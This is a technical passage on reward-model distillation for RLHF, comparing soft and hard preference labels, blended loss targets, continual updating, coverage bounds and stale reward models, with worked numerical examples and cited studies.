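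Fixed soft labels came last in four of the six rows and first in one, but the results are erratic. On HelpSteer2, replacing Llama with Zephyr raised the soft-label result by 8.5 points and lowered the learned-threshold result by 7.5, which is hard to explain by the labels alone.

These soft labels are probably biased, because strength of preference and probability of preference are different quantities. Ten people may all find one response slightly better. The true preference probability is then close to 1, but the baseline would still use about 0.65. A teacher's probability at least differs from pair to pair, and a developer can calibrate it. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against guessed probabilities than against distillation.

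The soft-label models retained more information about preference strength than the other two baselines. Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to the score differences of Llama models already trained on HelpSteer2, then used the thresholds to predict the human ratings on 448 test pairs. The soft-label model was off by 1.7 levels on average, compared with 2.2 for the margin model and 2.7 for the weighted one. Learning the thresholds during training reduced the error to 1.1.

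The main results don't include a plain hard-label model, but a separate analysis compares one with the learned-threshold method. On RewardBench, the hard-label model ranked 433 pairs wrongly and the learned-threshold model 282. The average score gap on wrongly ranked pairs was 3.8 for the hard-label model and 0.5 for the learned-threshold model. Part of that difference may only reflect score scale, since hard labels push scores apart without limit, while a penalty on the thresholds keeps the learned-threshold model's scores small. The error counts don't depend on scale, so they are better evidence that graded labels can help.

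### Disagreement between annotators

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) keep the vote shares as soft labels because they regard disagreement between annotators as a real difference in preferences. Taking the majority vote as the label instead treats the minority as mistaken. If 70% of annotators prefer the first response, the correct label is 0.7, and a reward model that learns to predict 1 leaves out the views of the other 30%.

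One approach trains several reward models and gives each a weighted vote, aiming for the weighted share of models that score a response higher to match the share of people who prefer it. When people split 70/30 on a pair, a single model that always picks the majority's choice has a squared error of at least 0.09. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four Llama-3-8B models had a lower average error on new prompts than any such single model could achieve.

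This result doesn't show that soft labels train a better single reward model. The limit of 0.09 applies only when each model's scores count as a yes-or-no vote. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a single reward model can give a preference probability of 0.7 with a score difference of 0.85. Halpern and colleagues also didn't compare training on vote shares with training on majority choices.

It is also hard to tell real disagreement from carelessness when few people judge each pair. In HelpSteer2, with an average of 3.5 annotators per pair, the majority option got 74% of the votes on average. Three annotators tossing coins would produce an average majority of 75%, and four would produce 69%. In the Reddit summary data, with 7.6 annotators per pair, the average majority was 84%, against about 64% for eight coin-tossers, so those votes clearly contain shared preferences. For the smaller panels,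 the averages alone don't show that a 2–1 vote reflects a two-to-one split in the population.

### Evidence from process reward models

The clearest result in favour of hard labels comes from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team. They trained models that score each step of a solution instead of the finished response. To label a step, they had a language model complete the solution eight times from that point. The soft label was the share of completions that reached the right answer. The hard label was 1 if at least one completion did, and 0 otherwise.

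In a first trial, the two kinds of label gave similar results. When the trained models chose the best of eight solutions, average accuracy across seven mathematics benchmarks was 65.5% with hard labels and 64.4% with soft ones. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, the models trained on each kind of label scored 40.2. Zhang and colleagues then built a set of 3 million examples and had an LLM judge check each solution for errors. They kept the 1.5 million examples for which the judge and the completions gave the same location for the error. The choice of label again made no significant difference on the full set, but hard labels did substantially better on both tests when the models were trained on the filtered set.

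These labels differ from preference probabilities because a step in a proof is either right or wrong, so its true label is 1 or 0, whereas a true preference probability can be 0.73. The completions also measure how often a particular model succeeds from that step. If the model succeeds from a correct step in three of eight completions, the soft label is 0.375, although it should be 1. The hard label is 1 if any completion succeeds, so it is right in this example, and with eight new completions at the same success rate it would be right 98% of the time.

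The hard rule errs in the opposite direction, by labeling some wrong steps as correct. If the model recovers from a wrong step in 10% of its attempts, at least one of eight completions will succeed 57% of the time, and the step gets a label of 1. Filtering can remove many of these mistakes, but it leaves correct steps with soft labels below 1. This would explain why hard labels did better only after filtering. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that noise hid the difference at first, and that soft labels add noise because they describe future success rather than whether the current step is correct. They add that eight completions give only a rough estimate. The hard labels were also trained with cross-entropy and the soft labels with squared error, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

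The result therefore fits the theory, which predicts an advantage only for soft labels that are close to unbiased. Menon and colleagues point out that a teacher's probabilities should mainly reflect uncertainty in the outcome itself, not gaps in the teacher's knowledge. When only one of two answers to a mathematics question is correct, everyone who checks them should agree, so a teacher's probability of 0.7 reflects only gaps in its knowledge. A hard label from an answer key is then better. A hard label from the teacher's own choice can't replace the key, because it turns 0.7 into 1 even when the teacher has picked the wrong answer.

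### Smoothing alone

Soft labels also prevent the student's scores from growing without limit. Label smoothing does the same using only the hard labels. It replaces every 1 with a constant such as 0.9, which carries no information about the individual pair. With 0.9, the loss for every pair is lowest at Δ_S = log 9 ≈ 2.2. *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (2021) cites earlier classifier studies that attribute much of distillation's benefit to this kind of regularisation.

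Suppose the preferred response has a true probability of being preferred of 0.55 in half the pairs and 0.97 in the other half, for an average of 0.76. Hard labels set this probability to 1 in every pair, which gives a mean squared error of 0.102. Of this, (1 − 0.76)² ≈ 0.058 arises because the labels are too confident overall, and 0.044 is the variance of the true probabilities between pairs. A constant target of 0.9 reduces the total error to 0.064, and a constant target of 0.76 reduces it to 0.044. Removing the remaining 0.044 requires labels that vary between pairs.

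A constant target of 0.9 also gives close pairs too much influence, because an undecided student gets a gradient of −0.40 on every pair. Accurate soft labels produce gradients of −0.05 on the close pairs and −0.47 on the clear ones, so a clear pair has about nine times as much influence as a close one. Giving close pairs less influence could improve the student's ranking as well as its probabilities, since a well-calibrated teacher is most often wrong about the winner on those pairs.

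*Constitutional AI* offers some evidence that smoothing can help even when the labels don't show which decisions are close. Its clamped labels amounted to a constant target of about 0.6 for the winner, and they worked better than the unclamped labels, although those also contained little information about close decisions. The small gains from soft labels in *RM-Distiller* could come from smoothing or from information about close decisions, and Afsharrad and colleagues didn't include a constant target among their baselines.

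Two controls, both using the teacher's existing labels, would show whether soft labels help because they carry information about each pair or only because they smooth the targets. One student could train on a constant equal to the teacher's average probability for its preferred response. Another could train on the teacher's probabilities after shuffling them between pairs, while keeping the preferred response in each pair the same. Shuffling preserves the overall distribution of confidence but removes the link between a label's confidence and its pair. If the student trained on the original labels does no better than these two, smoothing explains the gain.

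## Combining hard preference labels with distillation to limit drift

Developers often have human choices for some pairs and a teacher's probabilities for the same pairs or for many others. Training on both can limit drift, but "drift" can mean three problems, which different parts of the loss address.

A student drifts from true preferences when it copies the teacher's errors, and training on hard labels from people counters this. But hard labels also make the scale of the student's scores drift, because the loss always falls as the gap between the two responses' scores widens in the labelled direction. Soft labels counter this by giving the gap a finite target. A reward model can also drift from an earlier version of itself when training on new data changes its judgements on old data. Distilling from the earlier version limits this drift.

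Human labels can correct errors that the student would otherwise learn from the teacher, but they can also inflate the student's scores, which the teacher's soft labels help limit. The simplest compromise is a weighted sum of the two losses.

### The blended target

Let λ, between 0 and 1, be the weight on the hard label y. The combined loss for a pair is

L = λH(y, p_S) + (1 − λ)H(p_T, p_S).

Both terms contain the same two logarithms, log p_S and log(1 − p_S). Collecting their coefficients gives

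L = −t log p_S − (1 − t) log(1 − p_S), where t = λy + (1 − λ)p_T.

At a temperature of 1, the weighted sum therefore exactly equals a single cross-entropy against a blended target, t. The training loop can replace p_T with t instead of adding a second loss term.

Suppose λ = 0.3 and the teacher gives the first response a probability of 0.731. If a person also chose the first response, the target is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.731 ≈ 0.812, and the loss is lowest at Δ_S ≈ 1.46. If the person chose the second, the target is 0.7 × 0.731 ≈ 0.512, and the loss is lowest at Δ_S ≈ 0.05. The table repeats the calculation for other pairs with λ = 0.3.

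| p_T | Δ_T | Target if the person chose the first | Best Δ_S | Target if the person chose the second | Best Δ_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0 | 0.650 | 0.62 | 0.350 | −0.62 |
| 0.731 | 1.00 | 0.812 | 1.46 | 0.512 | 0.05 |
| 0.950 | 2.94 | 0.965 | 3.32 | 0.665 | 0.69 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.9993 | 7.26 | 0.699 | 0.84 |

Every target stays below 1, so the best score difference is always finite. A vote that agrees with a confident teacher hardly changes the target, while an opposing vote cuts the score difference from 6.91 to 0.84. At λ = 0.3, an opposing vote reverses the preference whenever p_T is below 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.714. At λ = 0.5 or more, the vote always decides which response the target favours.

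The first row shows a drawback of blending. When two responses are equally good, the hard label is arbitrary but still pushes their scores 0.62 apart. Such pairs can be common. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two responses had equal scores in about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset with AI-generated labels.

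### Temperatures other than 1

The identity fails when the soft-label term uses a temperature τ for both models and the hard-label term doesn't. With the usual factor τ² on the soft-label term, the gradient is

dL/dΔ_S = λ[σ(Δ_S) − y] + (1 − λ)τ[σ(Δ_S/τ) − σ(Δ_T/τ)].

The student's score difference now appears in two different logistic functions, σ(Δ_S) and σ(Δ_S/τ), so no single target can reproduce the sum. Without the τ² factor, the coefficient on the second bracket changes from τ to 1/τ. At τ = 4, that makes the soft-label term 16 times weaker relative to the hard-label term at the same λ.

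The next table gives the score difference at which the loss is lowest, for Δ_T = 1 and λ = 0.3.

| Setting | Person agrees with the teacher | Person disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 1.46 | 0.05 |
| τ = 4, with the factor τ² | 1.36 | 0.10 |
| τ = 4, without the factor | 2.75 | −2.08 |

The factor keeps the results close, but not equal, to those at τ = 1. Without it, the hard label dominates the loss, and a developer who raised the temperature to make training gentler would get larger score differences.

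Calibration doesn't cause this problem, because the student stays at τ = 1 and the identity holds with the calibrated p_T. The simplest approach is to calibrate the teacher first and then blend.

### Where the hard labels come from

Hard labels can limit the student's drift only if they come from a source other than the teacher. If y records which response the teacher prefers, a probability of 0.731 always becomes a target of 0.812. The student grows more confident in all of the teacher's choices, including the wrong ones.

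*Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained with two loss terms that both depend on the teacher. The teacher, a large language model, answers each question several times. If more than 70% of the attempts give the same answer, it becomes the reference answer. One loss term trains the reward model to give positive scores to responses that reach this answer and negative scores to the rest. The other compares responses in pairs and trains the reward model to rank correct responses above incorrect ones, and the teacher's correct responses above those of a smaller model.

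The first term fixes the zero point of the scores, which pairwise training leaves arbitrary. Neither term can correct a teacher that gives the same wrong answer every time, because both treat that answer as correct. Ranking the teacher's correct responses above the smaller model's could also teach the reward model to favour the teacher's style.

Human labels do less to limit drift if the teacher trained on them. A teacher that has memorised these labels gives the response that humans preferred in each pair a probability close to 1, so its soft labels nearly always agree with the hard ones. Labels that the teacher hasn't seen are much more likely to expose its mistakes.

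### Choosing λ

The best weight depends on how noisy the votes are and how biased the teacher is. Let q be the share of people who prefer the first response and b the teacher's error, p_T − q. Suppose the student learns from n similar pairs with the same q and b, and each pair has one vote. The student then effectively averages the n blended targets, and the expected squared error of that average is

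λ²q(1 − q)/n + (1 − λ)²b².

It is lowest at

λ = n/(n + q(1 − q)/b²).

With q = 0.73 and b = 0.05, the best weight is n/(n + 79). An isolated vote should get a weight of about 0.01, because its noise is much larger than the teacher's error. The best weight rises to 0.5 with 79 similar pairs and 0.86 with 500.

It follows from the formula that no single λ suits every dataset. A general bias towards long responses can show up in many pairs, which justifies a large λ. A question about an obscure legal rule may have no close counterpart in the data, so one vote on it should get little weight. Using one λ for the whole dataset is a compromise between these cases.

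Developers don't know q or b, so they have to choose λ by experiment. They can train students with several values of λ and compare their cross-entropy on human labels held out from both teacher and student training. The values should include 0 and 1, because blending may not help.

### Human and AI labels in separate datasets

In many projects, no pair has both a human label and an AI label. *Constitutional AI* trained its reward model on human comparisons for helpfulness and AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness. The human labels couldn't directly correct the AI's judgements of harm, because they concerned helpfulness. Lee and colleagues point out that *Constitutional AI* didn't directly compare human with AI feedback, so its results can't show what the mixture contributed.

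Separate datasets also limit score growth less reliably than blending. Blending gives every pair a finite target for its score gap, but when a pair has only a hard label, its loss keeps falling as the gap widens. If all the student's scores kept growing in proportion, the loss on the soft-labelled pairs would eventually rise and stop the growth. But training may widen the gaps on the hard-labelled pairs without changing the other scores, and then nothing in the loss limits those gaps.

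Lee and colleagues tested whether adding AI labels to human labels helps. They trained one reward model for summaries on human labels and another on both human and AI labels, then used each to train a policy. Human raters preferred the human-label policy to the supervised starting model in 74% of comparisons, and the combined policy in 71%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the combined policy won 48% of direct comparisons with the human-label policy. Corrected for summary length, the win rates over the starting model were 67% for human labels alone and 61% for the combination.

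This fits the formula for λ. The dataset had about 92,000 comparisons, so the noise in individual votes had largely averaged out, and a biased teacher could improve little. If the AI labels covered the same comparisons as the human ones, pooling the two sets was equivalent to blending them at λ = 0.5, which is probably too low with so many human labels.

A reward model trained only on AI labels also predicted human choices less accurately. It picked the summary that people preferred in 74.2% of held-out pairs, compared with 79.3% for a model trained on human labels, although both led to equally popular policies.

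Lee and colleagues suggest two other ways to combine the labels. One is to collect far more AI labels than human ones, since AI labels cost less. The other is to train a policy with AI feedback first, then ask people to compare its responses. People then judge the responses that the AI's preferences encouraged, where the AI's errors are easiest to find.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026), by Xia and colleagues, studies alignment with many AI labels and few human ones. It assumes that people and the AI each have their own preference probability for a pair, and calls the AI biased wherever the two differ. Liu, Shi and Sun's survey reports that the paper proves guarantees for recovering human preferences from such data. The survey adds that many systems still rely on some human supervision to maintain quality.

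Pooling the two datasets and weighting every label equally wastes the human labels. With 500 human labels and 50,000 AI labels, λ is effectively about 0.01. If the AI overstates the first response's chances by 0.05 on every pair, pooling reduces this error only to 0.0495. For 500 similar pairs, the formula above would give the human labels a weight of 0.86.

The developer can also use the human labels to measure the AI's bias and correct its labels before training. The AI would judge the 500 human-labelled pairs too, and the developer would average the differences between its probabilities and the votes. With q near 0.73, that average has a standard error of about 0.02. Subtracting the average from the AI's probabilities would leave an error of about 0.02 instead of 0.05, and the student could still learn from all 50,000 pairs. But 500 labels can reveal only common biases. A bias that affects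 one prompt in a hundred would appear in only about five of the labelled pairs.

### Filtering and weighting by confidence

A developer can also drop the pairs on which people and the teacher disagree, as *RM-Distiller* did in one of its settings. This removes some of the teacher's mistakes from the data but doesn't train the student to correct them.

Filtering also makes the remaining votes look more certain than people are. Suppose 73% of people prefer the first response and the teacher prefers it too. The filter removes the 27% of votes for the second response, so every remaining hard label is 1. It is therefore safer to train on the teacher's soft labels alone after filtering. Close decisions also become rarer, because the filter removes 45% of the pairs on which people split 55 to 45 but only 3% of those on which they split 97 to 3.

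*HPSv3++* (2026), a reward model for computer-generated images, used a milder filter. It discarded a human label only if two automatic judges both disagreed with it. Even so, the filter removed about a third of the labels on how well an image follows its prompt and more than a quarter of those on aesthetic quality. One of the judges was HPSv3, the reward model the project was meant to improve, so some of the discarded labels may have been ones that would have corrected HPSv3's errors.

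A developer can give each pair its own λ instead of removing pairs. One option is to give the teacher's label more weight when the teacher is confident, for example |2p_T − 1|, which is 0.90 at p_T = 0.95 and 0.46 at p_T = 0.73. At p_T = 0.5 the weight is zero, so the target depends entirely on one person's vote. If the responses really are equally good, that vote is random and the teacher's label, which was correct, is ignored.

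It is better to set the weight λ by the teacher's measured error on each type of prompt than by how close its probabilities are to 0.5, because a probability near 0.5 doesn't mean that the teacher is unreliable. If held-out human labels show that the teacher is well calibrated on tone but not on mathematics, λ should be higher for mathematics.

### Hard labels and score differences in one student

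Direct Reward Distillation and policy-Optimization (DRDO) combines hard preference labels and distillation in a single language model. Nath and colleagues gave this student model an extra output, called a reward head, that scores each response. The teacher is a separate reward model trained on the same preference pairs and hard labels.

The first loss term is the squared error between the score differences of the reward head and the teacher. The second uses the hard labels and acts on the probabilities with which the student generates text. If w is the winning response, l the losing one and π the student, this term is

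−α(1 − p_w)^γ log[π(w|x)/(1 − π(l|x))],

where p_w = σ(log π(w|x) − log π(l|x)). Here, α sets the weight of the hard-label term, and Nath and colleagues tuned it on validation data. A whole response usually has a tiny probability, so 1 − π(l|x) is almost exactly 1. The logarithm therefore mostly rewards the student for making the winner more likely, and the loser matters mainly through p_w.

The factor (1 − p_w)^γ reduces the weight of pairs the student already ranks correctly. With γ = 2, it is 0.01 when p_w is 0.9, 0.25 when p_w is 0.5 and 0.81 when p_w is 0.1. Nath and colleagues argue that this helps with close decisions, because the student keeps learning from a pair while p_w is near 0.5. But p_w measures the student's confidence, not how much people disagree. When people are evenly split, the term still pushes the student towards the response labelled as preferred, whereas a soft label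 of 0.5 would not move a student whose p_w is already 0.5.

In the main test, Phi-3-Mini, a small open language model, was trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries and then summarised news articles. With GPT-4o as judge, DRDO's summaries beat DPO's 79% to 81% of the time, and beat those from Fisch and colleagues' distillation method 78% to 81% of the time. On AlpacaEval's general instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, DRDO won about 62% of the time against each.

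DRDO's advantage was about the same on difficult data. Nath and colleagues trained one set of models on pairs with confident human labels and clearly different summaries, and another on pairs with uncertain labels and similar summaries. DRDO's win rate over DPO was 79.1% with the clear pairs and 79.8% with the difficult ones. Its win rate over the other distillation method was 80.9% with the clear pairs and 79.0% with the difficult ones. These results support DRDO, but they don't show that it does especially well on close decisions.

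The differences between methods were also much smaller when their summaries were compared with human-written ones. According to the reported win counts, the human summaries won 52.8% of the time against DRDO, 54.4% against the other distillation method and 58.5% against DPO. These small gaps are hard to reconcile with win rates near 80% when the methods were compared directly.

A smaller test removed each loss term in turn. On 40 prompts, the full method beat the version with only hard labels by 85% to 15%, and the version with only distillation by 90% to 10%. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few prompts. However, the distillation term trains the reward head, which doesn't write the summaries, so training on that term alone gave the model little direct training in writing better ones. The test shows that DRDO needs both terms, but not how to weight human labels when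 training a separate reward model.

### Updating a reward model over time

A reward model needs updating when policies start to produce new kinds of responses or developers collect new preferences. Training it only on the new preference pairs can make it less accurate on old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) introduced a way to limit drift in image classifiers. Before training on a new task, the method records the old network's outputs on the new images. A distillation loss then keeps the updated network close to those outputs while it learns the new labels. For a reward model, the old version's preference probability is p_old = σ(Δ_old), and the blended target is λy + (1 − λ)p_old.

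On the new pairs, this target can block the corrections that the update should make. Suppose the old model gives the first response a probability of 0.27, but a new human label favours it. With λ = 0.3, the target is 0.49, which still slightly favours the second response. Hard labels or a new teacher are better for the new pairs, with distillation from the old model limited to a saved sample of old ones. If the developer saves one number, Δ_old, with each old pair, the old model doesn't need to be run again.

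The saved differences also preserve the score scale on those pairs, which hard labels wouldn't do. Neither method determines the additive constant for each prompt, so a developer who relies on a score threshold needs to check that threshold after every update.

*COPR* (2024) applies this idea to policies instead of reward models. It trains a language model on a sequence of preference datasets. For each dataset, it starts from the previous policy and calculates how the best policy would divide its probability among the ranked responses to a prompt. It saves these distributions for a sample of prompts and uses them as constraints in later training.

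To calculate the distributions, COPR assigns evenly spaced rewards according to rank. Four responses get −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. With two responses, the rewards are −0.5 and 0.5, and the target log-odds of the better response are

log[π_old(w|x)/π_old(l|x)] + 1/β,

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Each comparison therefore raises the old log-odds by a fixed amount. This prevents unlimited growth but, unlike a teacher's soft labels, ignores how strong the preference was.

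COPR also adjusts the weight on old preferences automatically. At the start of an update, it measures how far the policy is from each saved set of distributions. It then raises the weight on a set if that distance grows during training and lowers it if the distance shrinks. A reward model could use the same rule to avoid a fixed λ. On its own benchmark, COPR did better than other continual learning methods, according to reward scores, GPT-4 and human judges.

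### Changing the gradient instead of the loss

*HPSv3++* protects old knowledge without a distillation loss. The older HPSv3 had learned from images by earlier generators, and the new data came from Qwen-Image, a more capable one. At each training step, the method computes one gradient on a batch of new pairs, g_new, and another on a batch of old pairs, g_ref. If their dot product is positive, a step along g_new should lower both losses, and the method uses g_new unchanged. Otherwise, it uses

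g_new − (g_new · g_ref/‖g_ref‖²) g_ref.

Suppose g_new = (3, −1) and g_ref = (0, 2). Their dot product is −2, so a step along g_new would raise the old loss. The formula changes the gradient to (3, 0), which is perpendicular to g_ref. A very small step in that direction leaves the loss on the old batch unchanged. Real steps are larger and one batch doesn't represent all the old data, so some forgetting can still occur.

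After this training, the model's score on the test for older images fell from 77.6% to 76.5%. On the new images, its score rose from 67.2% to 74.7% for aesthetic quality and from 67.4% to 79.8% for how well they followed their prompts, although the filter had also removed doubtful pairs from these test sets. The ablations don't include a model trained on the new pairs without the projection, so they can't show how much forgetting the projection prevented.

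The projection is also more demanding than distillation from saved scores. It needs the old human labels, here 285,000 pairs, and a second pass through the model at every step. *HPSv3++* calls the extra computation negligible, but it roughly doubles the computation per step when the batches are the same size.

The projection also does not preserve the score scale. Widening a correct gap on an old pair lowers the hard-label loss, so the method allows it. The spread of scores among images for the same prompt rose by 3.4% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the older generators, and by 102% for Qwen-Image. *HPSv3++* takes the wider spread as a sign that the model has become familiar with the new images, which is plausible because its accuracy on them also rose. But in policy training with the same KL penalty, the reward would now have about twice as much weight relative to that penalty on the new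 images. Halving all the scores would restore the old balance on the new images but also halve the reward's influence on the older ones.

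## Training pairs, coverage and the size of the student

The student's loss depends only on the pairs in its training set, so a student can match the teacher on all of them and still differ from it on new responses. Suppose a teacher gives an answer one point for each relevant fact, and every fact in the training responses takes about 50 words. A student that divides the number of words by 50 then reproduces the teacher's scores on those responses.

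| Response | Facts | Words | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in training | 3 | 150 | 3 | 3 |
| B, in training | 1 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| C, new | 2 | 400 | 2 | 8 |

Both models give A a 0.88 probability of beating B. C is a padded response with two facts in 400 words, unlike any response in the training data. The teacher gives C a 0.27 probability of beating A, while the student gives it 0.99. The KL divergence is zero on every training pair but about 3.1 on C and A. Training on another 10,000 pairs like A and B would leave the student unchanged, because length and number of facts rank the responses the same way in all of them. Training on pairs with padded responses would correct the student quickly, since the gradient on C and A is 0.72, not far below the maximum of 1.

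### Coverage and the convergence bound

Coverage describes how well the training responses represent the responses on which the student has to be accurate. *Beyond RLHF* defines it for a student that is a language model. One language model, μ, writes the training responses. The student should come to resemble an ideal language model, π*, whose response probabilities determine people's preferences. Let e(x,a) be the student's score for a response minus the score that π* implies, after centring both on their averages over μ's responses to the same prompt. Centring removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. The coverage coefficient C is the smallest number for which

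E_π*[e(x,a)²] ≤ C · E_μ[e(x,a)²]

holds for every candidate student. The left side averages over responses written by π* and the right side over responses written by μ.

If padded answers make up 1% of μ's responses but 30% of π*'s, a student that errs only on padded answers has about 30 times the squared error on π*'s responses as on μ's, so C is at least about 30. If μ never writes a padded answer, the right side is zero for that student, so no finite C exists.

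The bound concerns a teacher trained on n hard-labelled pairs and a student trained to match its preference probabilities on the same pairs. The proof assumes that preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model in which a response's strength is π*(a|x)^γ. It also assumes that the student comes from a finite set Π of language models that includes π*, and that each model's log-probabilities stay within R of their average. Finally, Π must contain an equivalent of every reward model the teacher could be, so that the student can match any teacher exactly. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

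D(π* ‖ student) ≤ K · (C/γ²) · log(|Π|/δ)/n,

where the left side is an average over prompts and K is a constant that grows with R. This is the O(1/n) rate: twice as many pairs halve the bound, and a coverage coefficient twice as large doubles it.

The proof starts from the fact that the student matches the teacher on every training pair. If a candidate's preference probabilities differ from the teacher's by more than 0.05 on average over μ's pairs, the chance that it matches the teacher on 200 random pairs is at most 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 29,000. A student that matches every training pair is therefore probably close to the teacher on other pairs from μ. The term log|Π| accounts for the number of candidates, since any of them might match by luck, and C extends the result from μ's responses to π*'s.

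Training the student directly on the hard labels gives a bound of the same form, so in this theory distillation on the same pairs gains nothing. The gain comes when the teacher labels other pairs. If a stronger language model writes the student's training responses, C log|Π| becomes

C₀ log|Π| + C_T log|T|,

where C₀ is the coefficient for the stronger model's responses and T is the set of possible teachers. The second term reflects the teacher's own error, which better pairs for the student can't reduce.

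The bound is useful for its dependence on C, but not for estimating how many pairs a developer needs. With γ = 0.5, the constants in the proof make K/γ² about 160,000 at R = 1 and nearly 4 billion at R = 2. Even R = 1 requires that no response be more than about seven times as likely as another, and response probabilities in real language models vary far more than that.

The theorem's student is a language model because *Beyond RLHF* aims for a model that can write responses. A reward model defines such a model in principle, by giving each response a probability proportional to e^(score/γ), but sampling from that distribution is intractable. Most of the proof concerns only scores, so coverage should matter in the same way for a separate scorer. But π* is then the wrong reference for coverage, because in policy training a scorer has to be accurate on whatever the policy writes, including padded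 answers that an ideal model would rarely produce.

The experiments in *Beyond RLHF* also departed from the theorem's fixed pairs, because the current version of the student generated new responses throughout training. Training this way took about 2.5 days on four GPUs for the summarisation task, compared with 3 hours for DPO on fixed pairs.

### Choosing the pairs

Developers often already have responses from the initial policy, and these match what the policy writes when training begins. Responses from several models vary more, which helps to break accidental correlations such as the one between facts and length. They can also introduce a new correlation between style and preference if one strong model wrote most of the preferred responses, because the student can then lower its loss by recognising that model's style. Pairing responses from the same model removes this cue.

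Responses from the current policy are the most relevant, but they become more alike as the policy settles on one way of answering. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that feedback can do little to correct a reward model's errors once the policy stops producing diverse alternatives. This is a reason to keep some responses from other models in the training set.

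Close pairs constrain the student's score differences most tightly, because the curvature of the loss, p_T(1 − p_T), is largest at 0.5. The teacher also picks the wrong response most often in these pairs. If its score differences have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, it picks the wrong response in 34% of pairs with a true difference of 0.2, but in only about 1 in 30,000 pairs with a true difference of 2. Soft labels limit the effect of these errors, because a teacher that gives a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.55 only moves the student's target score difference from 0.2 to −0.2.

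Training only on pairs with similar rewards leaves large reward differences uncertain. Suppose eight steps of 0.5 separate a poor answer from an excellent one, and the student's error on each step is independent with a standard deviation of 0.2. The total error over the whole range then has a standard deviation of about 0.57. A few direct comparisons between poor and excellent answers would reduce this error.

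Choosing pairs by how much the student and teacher disagree, |p_S − p_T|, may be better. This gap is also the size of the gradient. Both models score a batch of new responses, and the student trains on the pairs with the largest gaps. In the earlier example, this would select C against A and skip A against B. It would also select pairs on which the teacher is wrong and the student right, so people should check a sample. *RM-Distiller* addresses the same problem by refining pairs so that the two responses differ in a single detail, which removes the misleading cue.

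### Stale reward models

Coverage gets worse during policy training because the policy changes while the training pairs stay fixed. Lee and colleagues call the resulting reward model "stale". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an early example from Atari games, in which researchers trained a new agent with a frozen reward model. The agent's predicted score rose while its actual game score collapsed. In the control tasks of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (2023), a reward model's accuracy fell sharply when its inputs switched from a random policy's behaviour to a trained one's. A language model changes much more gradually during RLHF.

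*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) corrects the shift in language models without new labels. The method retrains the reward model on the old pairs but gives more weight to responses that the current policy has become more likely to write. Retraining after every few policy updates was enough to clearly outperform the baselines in summarisation and chat.

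However, reweighting can sharply reduce the effective sample size. If padded answers grow from 1% of responses to 30%, each old padded answer gets a weight of 30 and every other answer a weight of about 0.7. Then 10,000 old responses are equivalent to about 1,050 equally weighted ones. If the old data contains no padded answers, reweighting cannot add them.

A teacher avoids this limit because it can label new responses. In periodic redistillation, the developer pauses policy training, samples responses from the current policy, has the teacher score them, and trains the student on the new pairs along with some old ones. For example, a run might need 1.6 million scores, with a teacher that uses nine times as much compute per score as the student. Ten rounds with 10,000 new responses each need 100,000 teacher scores, which use as much compute as 900,000 student scores. The whole run uses compute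 equivalent to 2.5 million student scores, plus the retraining, compared with about 14 million if the teacher scored everything.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates the reward model on pairs that compare responses from before and after a policy update. Training on these pairs alone made the reward model slightly worse, although the policy declined less. The method therefore also uses preference data from the first round for stability.

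It isn't clear how often to update the student. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the policy's latest responses after every epoch of PPO and reports faster improvement in the policy. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* updates the reward model once for every two policy updates. A developer can instead score a small sample of current responses with both teacher and student at regular intervals, and redistill when the divergence between them rises.

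Redistillation keeps the student close to the teacher, but the teacher can become outdated too. If the teacher was never trained on padded answers and overrates them, the student learns the same error in every round, and the divergence between the two stays low. Only new human labels on the current policy's responses would reveal the error.

### Learning from the student's own judgements

*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distils teachers into a student that writes a critique of two responses and then picks the better one. This student is an LLM judge, not a reward model that returns a score. The student and its teachers all have 7 billion parameters, so the purpose is to combine the teachers' skills rather than to save compute.

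The method starts with three specialists, for mathematics, code and safety. Each learns by reinforcement learning on pairs from its own field, with a reward for naming the right response. The data comprises 74,086 pairs, split almost evenly between the fields. The student starts from the same base model as the specialists and writes eight judgements of each pair. The specialist for that field then computes the probability it would have given each token the student wrote. The training signal for a token is

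log P_teacher(token) − log P_student(token).

For example, if the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.1, the signal is −1.8, so training makes the token less likely. This stage does not use the preference labels.

Su and colleagues reweighted the loss to give each field equal influence, because judgements of mathematics are long and took up 63% of the tokens. Without the reweighting, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety. They also gave the specialists, but not the student, written criteria during distillation, such as checking code on edge cases.

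The main baseline was a single model trained by reinforcement learning on all three fields at once. The table lists average percentage accuracy over 16 benchmark subsets for two base models.

| Model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.3 | 63.1 |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 71.5 | 72.7 |
| RM-OPD student | 75.4 | 76.1 |
| Specialists, each in its own field | 77.4 | 75.1 |

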